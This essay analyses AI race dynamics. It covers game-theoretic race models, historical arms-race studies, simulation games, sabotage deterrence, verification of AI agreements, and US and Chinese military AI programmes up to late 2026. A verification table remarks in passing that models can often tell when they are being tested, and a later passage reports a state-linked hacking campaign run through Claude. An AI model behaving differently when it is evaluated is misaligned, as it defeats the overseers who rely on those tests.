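Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 1.5, and their capabilities turn out to be 1.2 and 0.9. The stronger team always wins, but how safely it wins depends on what the teams know.

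- If neither knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.75. The chance of disaster is 25 percent.
- If each knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half that number. The winner's safety is 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent.
- If both capabilities are public, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead, 0.3. With any more, the weaker team could overtake it by dropping all precautions. The chance of disaster is 70 percent.

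Averaging over all possible capabilities, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 1.5:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and in this case more teams make it more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that giving teams more information also increases the danger. But nearly all of that increase comes from teams learning their own capability. Once they know it, learning about the rival's raises the risk by two percentage points if the teams are bitter enemies, and slightly lowers it if they are milder rivals. The model therefore gives only weak support for keeping progress secret. The missile gap is another reason to doubt the case for secrecy,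 because even uninformed teams in the model know the correct range of capabilities, which the Americans of 1960 did not.

Both teams would gain from a binding promise to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, gives a formula for the average payoff, and calls the result of such competition a race to the bottom on safety. If the two teams are bitter enemies, each can expect a payoff of half the average safety level, which is about 0.24 when all capabilities are public. If both took full precautions, each could expect 0.5.

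But the teams in the model can't make promises, pause, attack the leader or catch a careless rival. They race only once, and all feel the same enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggested refinements, including unequal enmity, uncertainty about safety levels and a race that unfolds over time.

Later models add some of what is missing. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams compete over many rounds and share the market in proportion to their speed, but a team that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing. If skipping precautions doubles a team's speed, it takes two thirds of the market against a careful rival, instead of half. If the only drawback of precautions is lost speed, a 25 percent chance of being found out is enough to cancel that gain.

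*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can each choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed. The danger depends on how far the more advanced company has moved beyond what safety research can handle. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing (slowing down to let safety catch up) can last, since neither company gains by changing course alone. This is the assurance game again, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. Faster safety research and more patience both favor pacing, but a race is still possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development.

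### How often arms races ended in war

A country deciding whether to race also needs to know whether racing makes war more likely. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) studied 99 disputes between states. To identify arms races, Wallace multiplied the growth rates of the two sides' military efforts, so the result was high only if both were arming quickly. Growth of 10 percent on each side gives 100, while 20 percent on one side and 1 percent on the other gives 20. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

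In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) criticized Wallace's index and case coding. He tried to repeat the study with serious disputes among major powers from 1816 to 1970. By his count, 3 of the 13 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (23 percent), compared with 9 of the 73 that did not follow one (12 percent). With so few cases, chance could easily explain the difference.

Susan Sample's 1997 article *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* compared the rival measures and sets of disputes, and found a positive link between arming and war with all of them. Leaving out disputes between pairs of states in the two World Wars made little difference. The link is therefore probably real, though weaker than Wallace's figures suggest.

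It is harder to say whether the arming caused the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Two governments that already expect to fight will both buy weapons, and in that case the arming is a result of their conflict rather than its cause. Wallace also looked only at disputes, so his figures leave out arms races that never led to one. His figures are a reason to worry about a crisis between two countries that are arming fast, such as one over Taiwan, but they don't give the probability that an AI race would end in war.

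### Forty-three simulated races

Past arms races also can't show how leaders would behave if they thought AGI was months away. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, report on a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. Three of them ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Typically, two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

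Each turn covered two years. Every team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among AI projects. Teams made these choices without seeing each other's, and could keep their own choices secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, often by rolling dice. At least 39 of the games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Companies almost always raced when research was public. They urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves until near the end. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, usually with cyber operations and sometimes with military force. A few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

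Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were rare. When teams reached one, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Cheating was harder when players had put more effort into verification. Deals drafted in a hurry at the end mostly failed. In almost every game, facilitators asked the winning team whether it wanted to delay its system over safety concerns, and no team ever did.

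That last result is worrying, since many players knew the risks well. But the game had a final turn, after which nobody had to live with the consequences, and a secret offer to cheat may have prompted players to consider cheating. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the study. They built the game so that companies would pull ahead of governments that failed to act, so this result is not independent evidence. Facilitators had filled out a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, and the findings are often no more precise than "quite a few". The games are better at revealing possibilities that the 2013 model omits, such as an attack by the runner-up, than at showing how likely they are.

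### Racing to keep a lead

Aschenbrenner thought that a large lead would make AI safer. A "healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," he wrote in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, because the United States could use part of it for extra safety work. Armstrong's model partly supports him. When capabilities are public and enmity is 1, a team 0.3 ahead runs a 70 percent risk of disaster, while a team one point ahead can be completely safe without losing the race.

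This only works if the leader knows how far ahead it is, keeps the lead and is willing to give some of it up. Model theft and fast copying threaten the lead. The leader may also be unwilling to give any of it up. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would be aligned. They also quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." Officials who think that way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid losing to a rival. In Armstrong's terms, their enmity is above 1, which the model doesn't cover.

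Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States could safely reach the point at which Aschenbrenner wanted it to offer China a deal. China might start a war before then, and if it refused the deal, disarming it or overthrowing its government could bring extremely heavy losses. The United States made an earlier offer, the Baruch Plan, when it alone had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union kept building its own bomb.

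The strongest argument for racing is that holding back might leave a country helpless if its rival wins anyway. A government can reduce that risk without making speed its main aim, for example by protecting its models from theft and its nuclear forces from cyber attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race if it is certain its rival will race regardless, but they think no government is in that position.

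### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a different policy with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM, each great power would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence. The threatened attacks would start with covert sabotage, escalate to overt cyberattacks, and include bombing data centers only as a last resort. They named the policy after mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side starts a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

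In the original prisoner's dilemma, the threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. If it cuts the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, the game becomes an assurance game, and country A should hold back as long as the chance that B races is below one third. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that threatening sabotage would cost less than an all-out race and be less likely to fail. Unlike a treaty, it also doesn't require trust.

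Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the idea seriously but list several ways it could go wrong. Important AI projects will probably improve their defenses, partly by using AI to find and fix their software flaws. If sabotage and cyber attacks stop working, only missiles are left. A government might also wrongly believe that a data center was training a forbidden system, and fire on it. Deterrence also works only if each side knows what the other won't tolerate, but nobody has defined the point at which an AI project becomes too dangerous, and that point would keep moving as software improved.

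Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would risk nuclear war over a rival's seemingly harmless computer work. They think one might if the rival's AI was plainly improving itself rapidly, but by then an attack might come too late. In games of Intelligence Rising, runners-up did attack, which suggests that the threat could be credible. But the leaders had kept going, so fear of an attack had not deterred them.

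Even successful deterrence would probably be temporary. Better algorithms and chips reduce the computing power needed for a given result, so a dangerous project might eventually fit into buildings too small to find. The delay could still be valuable if governments used it to reach an agreement, though sabotage could make them too hostile to try.

### What verification would have to do

Cooperation avoids the danger of escalation but brings back the problem of cheating. The matrices show roughly how good verification would have to be. Suppose that A and B agree to hold back, and that each has a probability d of catching the other before cheating brings an advantage. If B catches A, B races too. In the original prisoner's dilemma, A gets 3 by complying and can expect 4(1 − d) + 2d by cheating, so complying is better if d is above 50 percent. Verification can be less reliable if both sides fear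 a race more. If a shared race is worth only 1, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think, the threshold falls to about 33 percent.

Detection also has to come in time. The West did not learn the size of the Soviet biological weapons program until about fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Training a frontier model is currently easier to spot than growing anthrax, because it takes very large data centers.

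| Method | What it could show | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where the large data centers are and roughly how big they are | Available now |
| Tests of finished models | Whether a model has dangerous abilities | Developers and outside testers use them, but models can often tell that it is a test |
| Signed reports from chips | A chip's firmware and security settings | Some commercial chips produce them, mainly to protect cloud customers |
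| Chips that record or limit their own use | Whether a country has trained a larger model than it agreed to | Proposed for use in AI agreements |
| Inspectors in data centers | Whether the chips and their uses match what a country declared | Common in nuclear agreements, but only proposed for the United States and China on AI |

Existing methods could help confirm that a country is not building a huge secret data center, but they could not confirm that a known data center is following rules about what can be trained there. The proposed methods are meant to fill that gap, but they would have to work on equipment that a hostile government owns and can tamper with.

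Governments would also have to decide how to respond to a country that breaks the agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for enforcement and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Cheaper computing could make an agreement between only two states obsolete by allowing projects in other countries to compete. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, though most of these projects could not compete with the largest companies today.

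Researchers could do much of the work still needed to verify an agreement on AI. Inspectors need to know whether a training run broke the rules, but companies and armed forces will resist if inspections also reveal how their models work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe limiting what verification reveals as a central research problem. Computer scientists and chip engineers could develop methods that protect this information, then try to defeat them before any government relies on them. Others could estimate how soon better algorithms will make large data centers unnecessary, so that negotiators know how long an agreement based on monitoring those centers could last.

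American and Chinese researchers could also work together on safety techniques that both countries would use. Rendall and colleagues think this might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail, because whoever built a superintelligent system first would know more about aligning it. The two governments would have to choose topics that don't improve the other side's weapons.

This research may sometimes make an agreement harder to reach, as studies of muffled explosions did for a complete nuclear test ban. Like the 1963 test ban treaty, an early AI agreement might cover only what each side can detect, such as the largest training runs. It would then leave out smaller runs and most military uses of existing models.

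## 2017–2026: what China is building

In the assurance game, a country should race only if its rival is likely to race too. Americans who apply this reasoning to China often fail to distinguish building military AI from racing to AGI. China's armed forces are certainly building military AI, and they publicly advertise for suppliers. But most of the public evidence suggests that the Chinese state is not racing to AGI, or not yet.

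### From machines to "intelligentized" war

Chinese leaders describe three steps in modernizing the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces. Mechanization meant acquiring modern machinery. Informatization connects it through networks and data. "Intelligentization" adds AI and other new technologies to analyze the data and speed up decisions. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), reports that the PLA is now working on informatization and intelligentization together.

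The PLA hopes to paralyze an opponent by striking the sensors, communication links and command posts that let enemy forces work together, without having to destroy every ship and aircraft. It wants AI to help find the weak points. The government's 2017 AI plan had already called for AI to support military command, war games and defense equipment. Americans remember the plan mostly for its goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, which comes up in practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI (Lin 2026, *Forged in a Knife Fight*).

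At a parade in September 2025, the PLA showed robotic ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to accompany piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade is good evidence that the vehicles exist, but observers can't tell from it how autonomously they can operate, because that depends on software, and a remotely piloted drone on a truck looks the same as an autonomous weapon.

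The PLA is also working on drone swarms. Probasco and colleagues found that it had asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. With that many aircraft, each would have to do much of its own flying, but a person could still approve every attack.

### Nine thousand requests

When the PLA wants to buy something, it often publishes a request for proposals, which describes the product and invites companies to bid. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 unclassified requests related to AI from January 2023 to December 2024. They picked these out of a larger set with keyword searches and a language model, and used a model to translate them. They then read a large subset themselves, going back to the Chinese text, and concentrated on intelligence, communications, command and targeting. Among other things, the PLA asked for:

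- software to predict social unrest and political tensions from news, social media and business data
- AI that identifies submarines from sonar data, and better homing for torpedoes
- algorithms that determine a satellite's orbit and detect anomalies in it
- a deepfake system that would gather material in at least ten languages and replace people's faces in videos
- a platform for simulating ways to trick people into revealing sensitive information
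- fast machine translation of Ukrainian documents

Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking objects. A few were for software to assess damage after a strike. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines short, often three to six months, so the PLA seems to be trying out many ideas quickly.

A request does not show that anyone delivered the product or that it worked. The figure of 9,000 is also less alarming than it sounds, because it includes requests for virtual reality equipment and data management as well as targeting software. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by task, since many were vague or covered several tasks, so we can't tell from their study how much of the effort goes into deepfakes or submarines. Other researchers would struggle to check the study, because the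 requests are no longer online. It also leaves out classified programs, which probably include the most sensitive weapons. Even so, the requests are much better evidence than the parade, because the PLA wrote them to get products rather than to impress foreigners.

Many of the requests respond to American strengths, especially submarines and satellites. In Richardson's terms, they look like ky, a reaction to the rival's arms. They do not show whether China is frightened or greedy, because a government that feared the US Navy and one that planned to invade Taiwan would both want to find American submarines. There is some evidence of greed. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* describes the 2026 report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The commission, which had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, found that the PLA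 was still making steady progress toward being ready to invade Taiwan in 2027, though this does not show that China has decided to invade.

### Data, trust, tests and chips

Chinese military writers are less confident about AI than the parade suggests. CSET's *The AI race* (2026) mentions a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. These writers commonly name data, trust, testing and chips as obstacles.

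Software that recognizes targets has to be trained on many examples, but China has little combat data of its own because it has not fought a major war since 1979. Commanders may not trust a program's advice without an explanation. Testing would help, but no exercise can fully reproduce how an American fleet would jam and deceive Chinese sensors.

According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA hopes that AI decision support systems will make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. This could backfire, because an officer who has trouble judging a situation will also have trouble noticing when the software is wrong.

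Chips are the obstacle that Washington watches most closely. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, the commission concluded in its 2026 report that the PLA is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips because Huawei and other Chinese makers still lag behind. The commission wrote that these chips "underpin" China's "intelligentization drive," in a passage quoted by the Greek newspaper Ta Nea in *Κίνα* (2026). But spotting a ship in a satellite image takes far less computing power than training a frontier model, and Chinese chips are probably good enough for much of what the PLA asked for in 2023 and 2024.

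### How civilian models reach the PLA

China's defense conglomerates have struggled to develop AI, so the government encourages the PLA to buy from civilian companies and universities, a policy known as military-civil fusion. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, which went to 1,560 organizations. State-owned companies and research institutions with old ties to the PLA still won the most contracts. But of the 338 organizations with at least two contracts, nearly three quarters were newer vendors that reported no state ownership.

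The PLA can use a company's language model without buying it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so a military unit can download one, run it on its own computers and adapt it with secret documents without the developer knowing. Contractors also do this work. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, studied hundreds of procurement tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and found that private companies won most of the contracts to integrate its models.

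Some American politicians suspect closer cooperation. The chairmen's report of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published on November 20, has an annex on the PLA's Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, the Beijing company, also known as Z.ai, that makes the GLM models. It describes open models as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent and calls for an American alternative. China may have such a strategy, but publishing the weights also makes the models available to everyone else, including the US military.

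The PLA can use nearly any Chinese advance in civilian AI, and many American ones. It could therefore take over a civilian AGI quickly, at least for hacking or planning. This does not show that the government is trying to build AGI.

### The case that the state is not racing to AGI

In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China was not racing toward AGI. They wrote that most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably would not reach it. Top leaders had not made AGI a national goal. They wanted AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports, and their AI+ initiative promotes its use by businesses. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project.

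Official plans since then have kept the same emphasis. In October 2025, the Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for AI throughout the economy and for more unmanned and intelligent combat forces. China's legislature approved the plan in March 2026. The next month, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found that China did "not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence."

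Plans can mislead, but the government has also made sacrifices for its policy. The United States approved the sale of Nvidia's H200, a somewhat less advanced chip, to China. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that China in effect blocked imports to make its companies buy Chinese chips. The government would probably have taken the chips if it expected AGI to settle the contest within a few years. Refusing them makes more sense if it expects a long competition and does not want to depend on American suppliers.

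The growing use of AI in China also fits a policy of putting it to use. Chinese models processed about 500 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December 2025, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting good news, and the figure doesn't show what research the government pays for.

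China is competing in AI even if it is not racing to AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress" because of shortages and government policy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains one of these races. Open models need less computing power to use, so factories can adopt them widely, and those factories then produce data that foreign competitors don't have. The commission warned that China might gain an advantage this way even if limits on training chips succeed.

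### The case that it is, or soon will be

Several Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it his company's primary objective, and that September he described it as a step toward superintelligence. These companies are separate from the state, as American companies are, and Americans who warn of a race are rarely reassured that their own government has no AGI program. The Chinese government also has more power than the American one to direct private companies.

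Chinese AI companies aren't far behind American ones. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model available, in early 2027. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, answered that it "won't take that long," Hindustan Times reports. He was promoting his company, but Chinese developers had been about six months behind for some time.

The state supports these companies, but that doesn't mean it supports building AGI. Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China should master core AI technologies, including chips and basic software. Spending on chips would help both an AGI program and the car industry, so it doesn't show which one the leadership has in mind.

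China could also be hiding an AGI program, as the Soviet Union hid its bioweapons program, Biopreparat. But an AGI program would need huge numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce in China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by Hindustan Times, estimates that nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power comes from remote access to chips and another fifth from smuggled ones. The rented chips are often in foreign data centers, such as those in Malaysia, which would be a poor place for a secret state project. A program large enough to win a race would have to take many of the remaining chips from companies that already complain of shortages. It could stay secret for a while, but probably not for as long as a bioweapons program.

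China could change its policy later, which is more worrying. Stalin ordered a crash program for the atomic bomb only after Hiroshima. Chinese leaders might order one for AGI if an American company came visibly close to building it, and they would already have skilled companies and a growing supply of domestic chips. The bank UBS expects Chinese firms to make nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025.

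The evidence up to December 2026 therefore favors Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke on what the state is doing now, but it offers much less assurance about 2028. The concerns of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also seem to have broadened since 2024. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has a chapter on China's attempt to control AI technology "from wafer to weights," meaning from chips to finished models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the report makes 30 recommendations and focuses on AI, chips and data security.

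### What "six months behind" measures

Most estimates of the gap between the two countries measure a delay. If an American model reaches a certain score in January and a Chinese model reaches it in July, China is six months behind on that test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collects several estimates from the autumn of 2026.

| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Gap |
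|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, September | The best open-weight models with the best models of any kind | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Zhipu's GLM 5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese with Western models, if limits on chips and copying take effect | Up to 9 months |
| Artificial Analysis | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an index of many tests | 47 points to 65 |

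The gap in points between American and Chinese models can grow even if the delay in months stays the same. Suppose American models gain 12 points a year on some index and Chinese models follow six months later, so the gap is 6 points. If progress in both countries then doubles in speed, the same six-month delay produces a gap of 12 points. Part of the gap in Artificial Analysis's index also comes from a change to its tests in the autumn of 2026, because the Chinese models did slightly worse on the new ones.

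These tests mostly cover civilian tasks, and they cover only released models, so they miss any better model that a company keeps for itself. They may also make companies that train on the answers of American models look more capable than they are, since copying helps a follower catch up but may not help it take the lead. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to such copying. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on it.

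*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rated China level with the G7 countries and their partners on AI models. It rated the G7 group dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, and China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices. The rating on models need not contradict the estimates that China is six months behind. An economist may reasonably call a six-month lag parity, because customers will accept a slightly older model at a lower price, while Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months could be decisive.

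The gap in models may now widen. In November 2026 the United States made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips abroad. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, has admitted that his company will train its models more slowly, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases. Large companies have stockpiles of chips, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and other small developers do not earn enough from other businesses to survive a long pause. Chinese factories can't make up the shortfall quickly. CXMT, a memory maker, has begun producing a type of memory that AI chips need, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

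When the AI company SenseTime released a model on November 17, more than ten Chinese chipmakers had already made it run on their hardware, Global Times reported. Most military users need only to run a finished model, which is much easier than training a new one. The PLA can do a great deal with a nine-month-old model, but a nine-month delay would matter far more in a race to AGI, especially if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

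### Scientists with access but little room to refuse

Some Chinese AI researchers speak directly to the country's rulers. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018, as did Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University in April 2025. The government has not started an AGI program, which fits the advisers' doubts about AGI, but it had other reasons not to, including the shortage of chips and the need for economic growth. The records that could show whether the advisers changed any minds are secret.

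Researchers have had more visible success in putting safety on the official agenda. In February 2025, leading Chinese scientists and policy experts, with government support, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The association proposed international cooperation to prevent major AI risks. That July, Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan that also called for safe and controllable AI. Both the association and the plan deal with civilian AI, and neither is known to have led the PLA to cancel or delay a project.

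Chinese scientists have also signed warnings with foreign colleagues. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and other Chinese researchers joined Bengio and Hinton in proposing limits that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. Like the early Pugwash meetings, the meeting let scientists learn what the other side feared. Such contacts have become harder. The Wire China notes that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which helped organize the meeting, on a trade blacklist, and that the international network of safety institutes left out Chinese institutions.

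Open refusal is much riskier in China than it was at Google. Workers can't form independent unions, and a 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Chinese AI staff are not known to have held a public protest on the scale of the one against Project Maven. The PLA advertises for bidders, so a company can probably decline military work quietly by not bidding. But 1,560 organizations won AI contracts in two years, so the PLA would seldom have trouble finding a replacement. A company that publishes its models' weights also can't keep the military from using them.

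The few people who can train a frontier model are harder to replace, and they could leave the country. A Shanghai investor quoted by Hindustan Times worries that top engineers might leave because of the chip shortage, rather than for reasons of conscience.

Chinese scientists trying to change policy from inside may only have to persuade a few people. Evangelista argued that Soviet scientists could sometimes change policy because they only had to convince a handful of leaders. According to Gertz, the commission found that Xi's purges of the military have concentrated authority over war more than at any time since Mao. But advisers learn from purges not to bring unwelcome news. Scientists can also use their access to leaders to push for more weapons, as Ovchinnikov did, reportedly by warning about the Pentagon. A Chinese scientist who wanted money for an AGI program could show the leadership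 the American commission's 2024 recommendation.

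## 2017–2026: what the United States and Europe are building

On January 9, 2026, US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth sent senior commanders the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), in which he called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins." He told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." European governments are also buying military AI, but mostly because they fear Russia and are no longer sure that the United States would protect them.

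Hegseth did not define "alignment". He may have meant it as AI researchers do, but since the memo was about bureaucratic delay, he could also have meant agreement among offices. Either way, he was accepting weaker checks to move faster. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, and he wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding.

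The strategy started seven projects, with first demonstrations due in six months. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to the "kill chain," the steps between finding a target and striking it. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years." GenAI.mil gives the Pentagon's three million soldiers and civilians access to commercial models.

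### A very large request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $75 billion for drones and defenses against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). About $54 billion of this would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones with US commandos and had $225.9 million the year before. The Pentagon told Task & Purpose that the $54 billion combines all its unmanned programs in one request for the first time, so some of this roughly 240-fold increase is a change in bookkeeping.

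Only about 8 percent of the money is for autonomy. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* divides $53.6 billion into $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for countering drones, $13.5 billion for supplying troops under attack, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy," and $4.3 billion for institutions and staff. Many of the drones the Pentagon buys will still need a pilot.

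Congress had not agreed to the plan by the autumn. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the $53.6 billion depends on a separate spending package, which the House Appropriations Committee called "risky and uncoordinated." The Senate committee's regular defense bill included $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone equipment. By June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was already considering how many expensive weapons to give up for cheap autonomous ones if the package failed (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

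Meanwhile, Hegseth is reorganizing the department. On September 30 he created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* points out that the president can set up the command himself, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the buying powers Hegseth wants may require a new law.

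### Maven in Iran

Project Maven, which Google left in 2018, has grown from software that labels drone video into the Maven Smart System, the main American targeting platform. The government owns it and Palantir develops it. The system puts satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and maps on one screen, where an officer can pick out a target, compare ways of attacking it and follow the result.

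*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that in 2024 the Pentagon planned for Maven to have thousands of users at five of its major commands. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior research official, said there were about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran, took place between those two months.

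The most widely quoted numbers from that campaign come from officials who favor the system. The Pentagon said it used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said at a conference that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, a result he called "magic on the battlefield."

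According to an unnamed official at the agency that analyzes satellite images, analysts could process fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, 1,000 once software recognized objects in the images, and 5,000 after the Pentagon added Anthropic's Claude to streamline the work. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, cites the official in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment.

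But American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and averaged only about 500 a day even in the first four days. If the official's figure is right, they could process at least ten times as many targets as they struck. Finding targets no longer held them back, and they were probably limited more by aircraft, munitions, and the time people need to check and approve a strike. Stanley himself wondered whether the supply chain could sustain that pace for months.

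Faster strikes did not win the war either, and Steckler writes that the bombing struggled to produce favorable results. He compares it to Vietnam, where the number of sorties was a notoriously poor measure of success. An airstrike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers and is under formal investigation. Steckler does not claim that AI chose the school, but an officer who has to review many more targets a day has less time for each one unless the number of reviewers also grows.

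There is much less evidence that AI played a role in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had used Claude, but nobody has explained publicly what for. The Pentagon might have used it to plan a helicopter route or to summarize a document.

### Frontier models on secret networks

On May 1, 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers allowed on its most secret networks from one to eight, according to War on the Rocks. GenAI.mil now offers models from OpenAI and xAI alongside Google's Gemini (ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*). War on the Rocks found that the Pentagon had not added the evaluators, facilities or lawyers needed to test the additional models. In May 2025, the Pentagon had cut the staff of its weapons testing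 office by nearly 74 percent.

The Pentagon can't easily train these models on classified data. Mazol said that it is not allowed to use commercial data centers for this, and that secure computing power is one of its biggest problems. The spending package before Congress includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, apparently for the program Mazol calls "AI Arsenal." Until that infrastructure is built, the armed forces will mostly use models that companies trained for general use.

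Much less is public about cyber operations. In August 2025 DARPA finished a two-year contest in which AI systems searched widely used software for flaws. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted, repaired 43 of them, and found 18 real ones. DARPA wanted the tools for defense, but finding a flaw is also the first step in an attack. Three months later Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few. This is one company's account, and China denies such charges. If it is correct, the American lead in models did not stop China from using an American model against foreign targets.

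### What a drone needs besides a good model

Steckler studied how quickly the US military could adopt AI, using autonomous drones as a case study. He drew on his own service and on interviews with Pentagon officials, engineers and Ukrainian soldiers, and sorted the obstacles into eight kinds.

| Obstacle | One of Steckler's examples |
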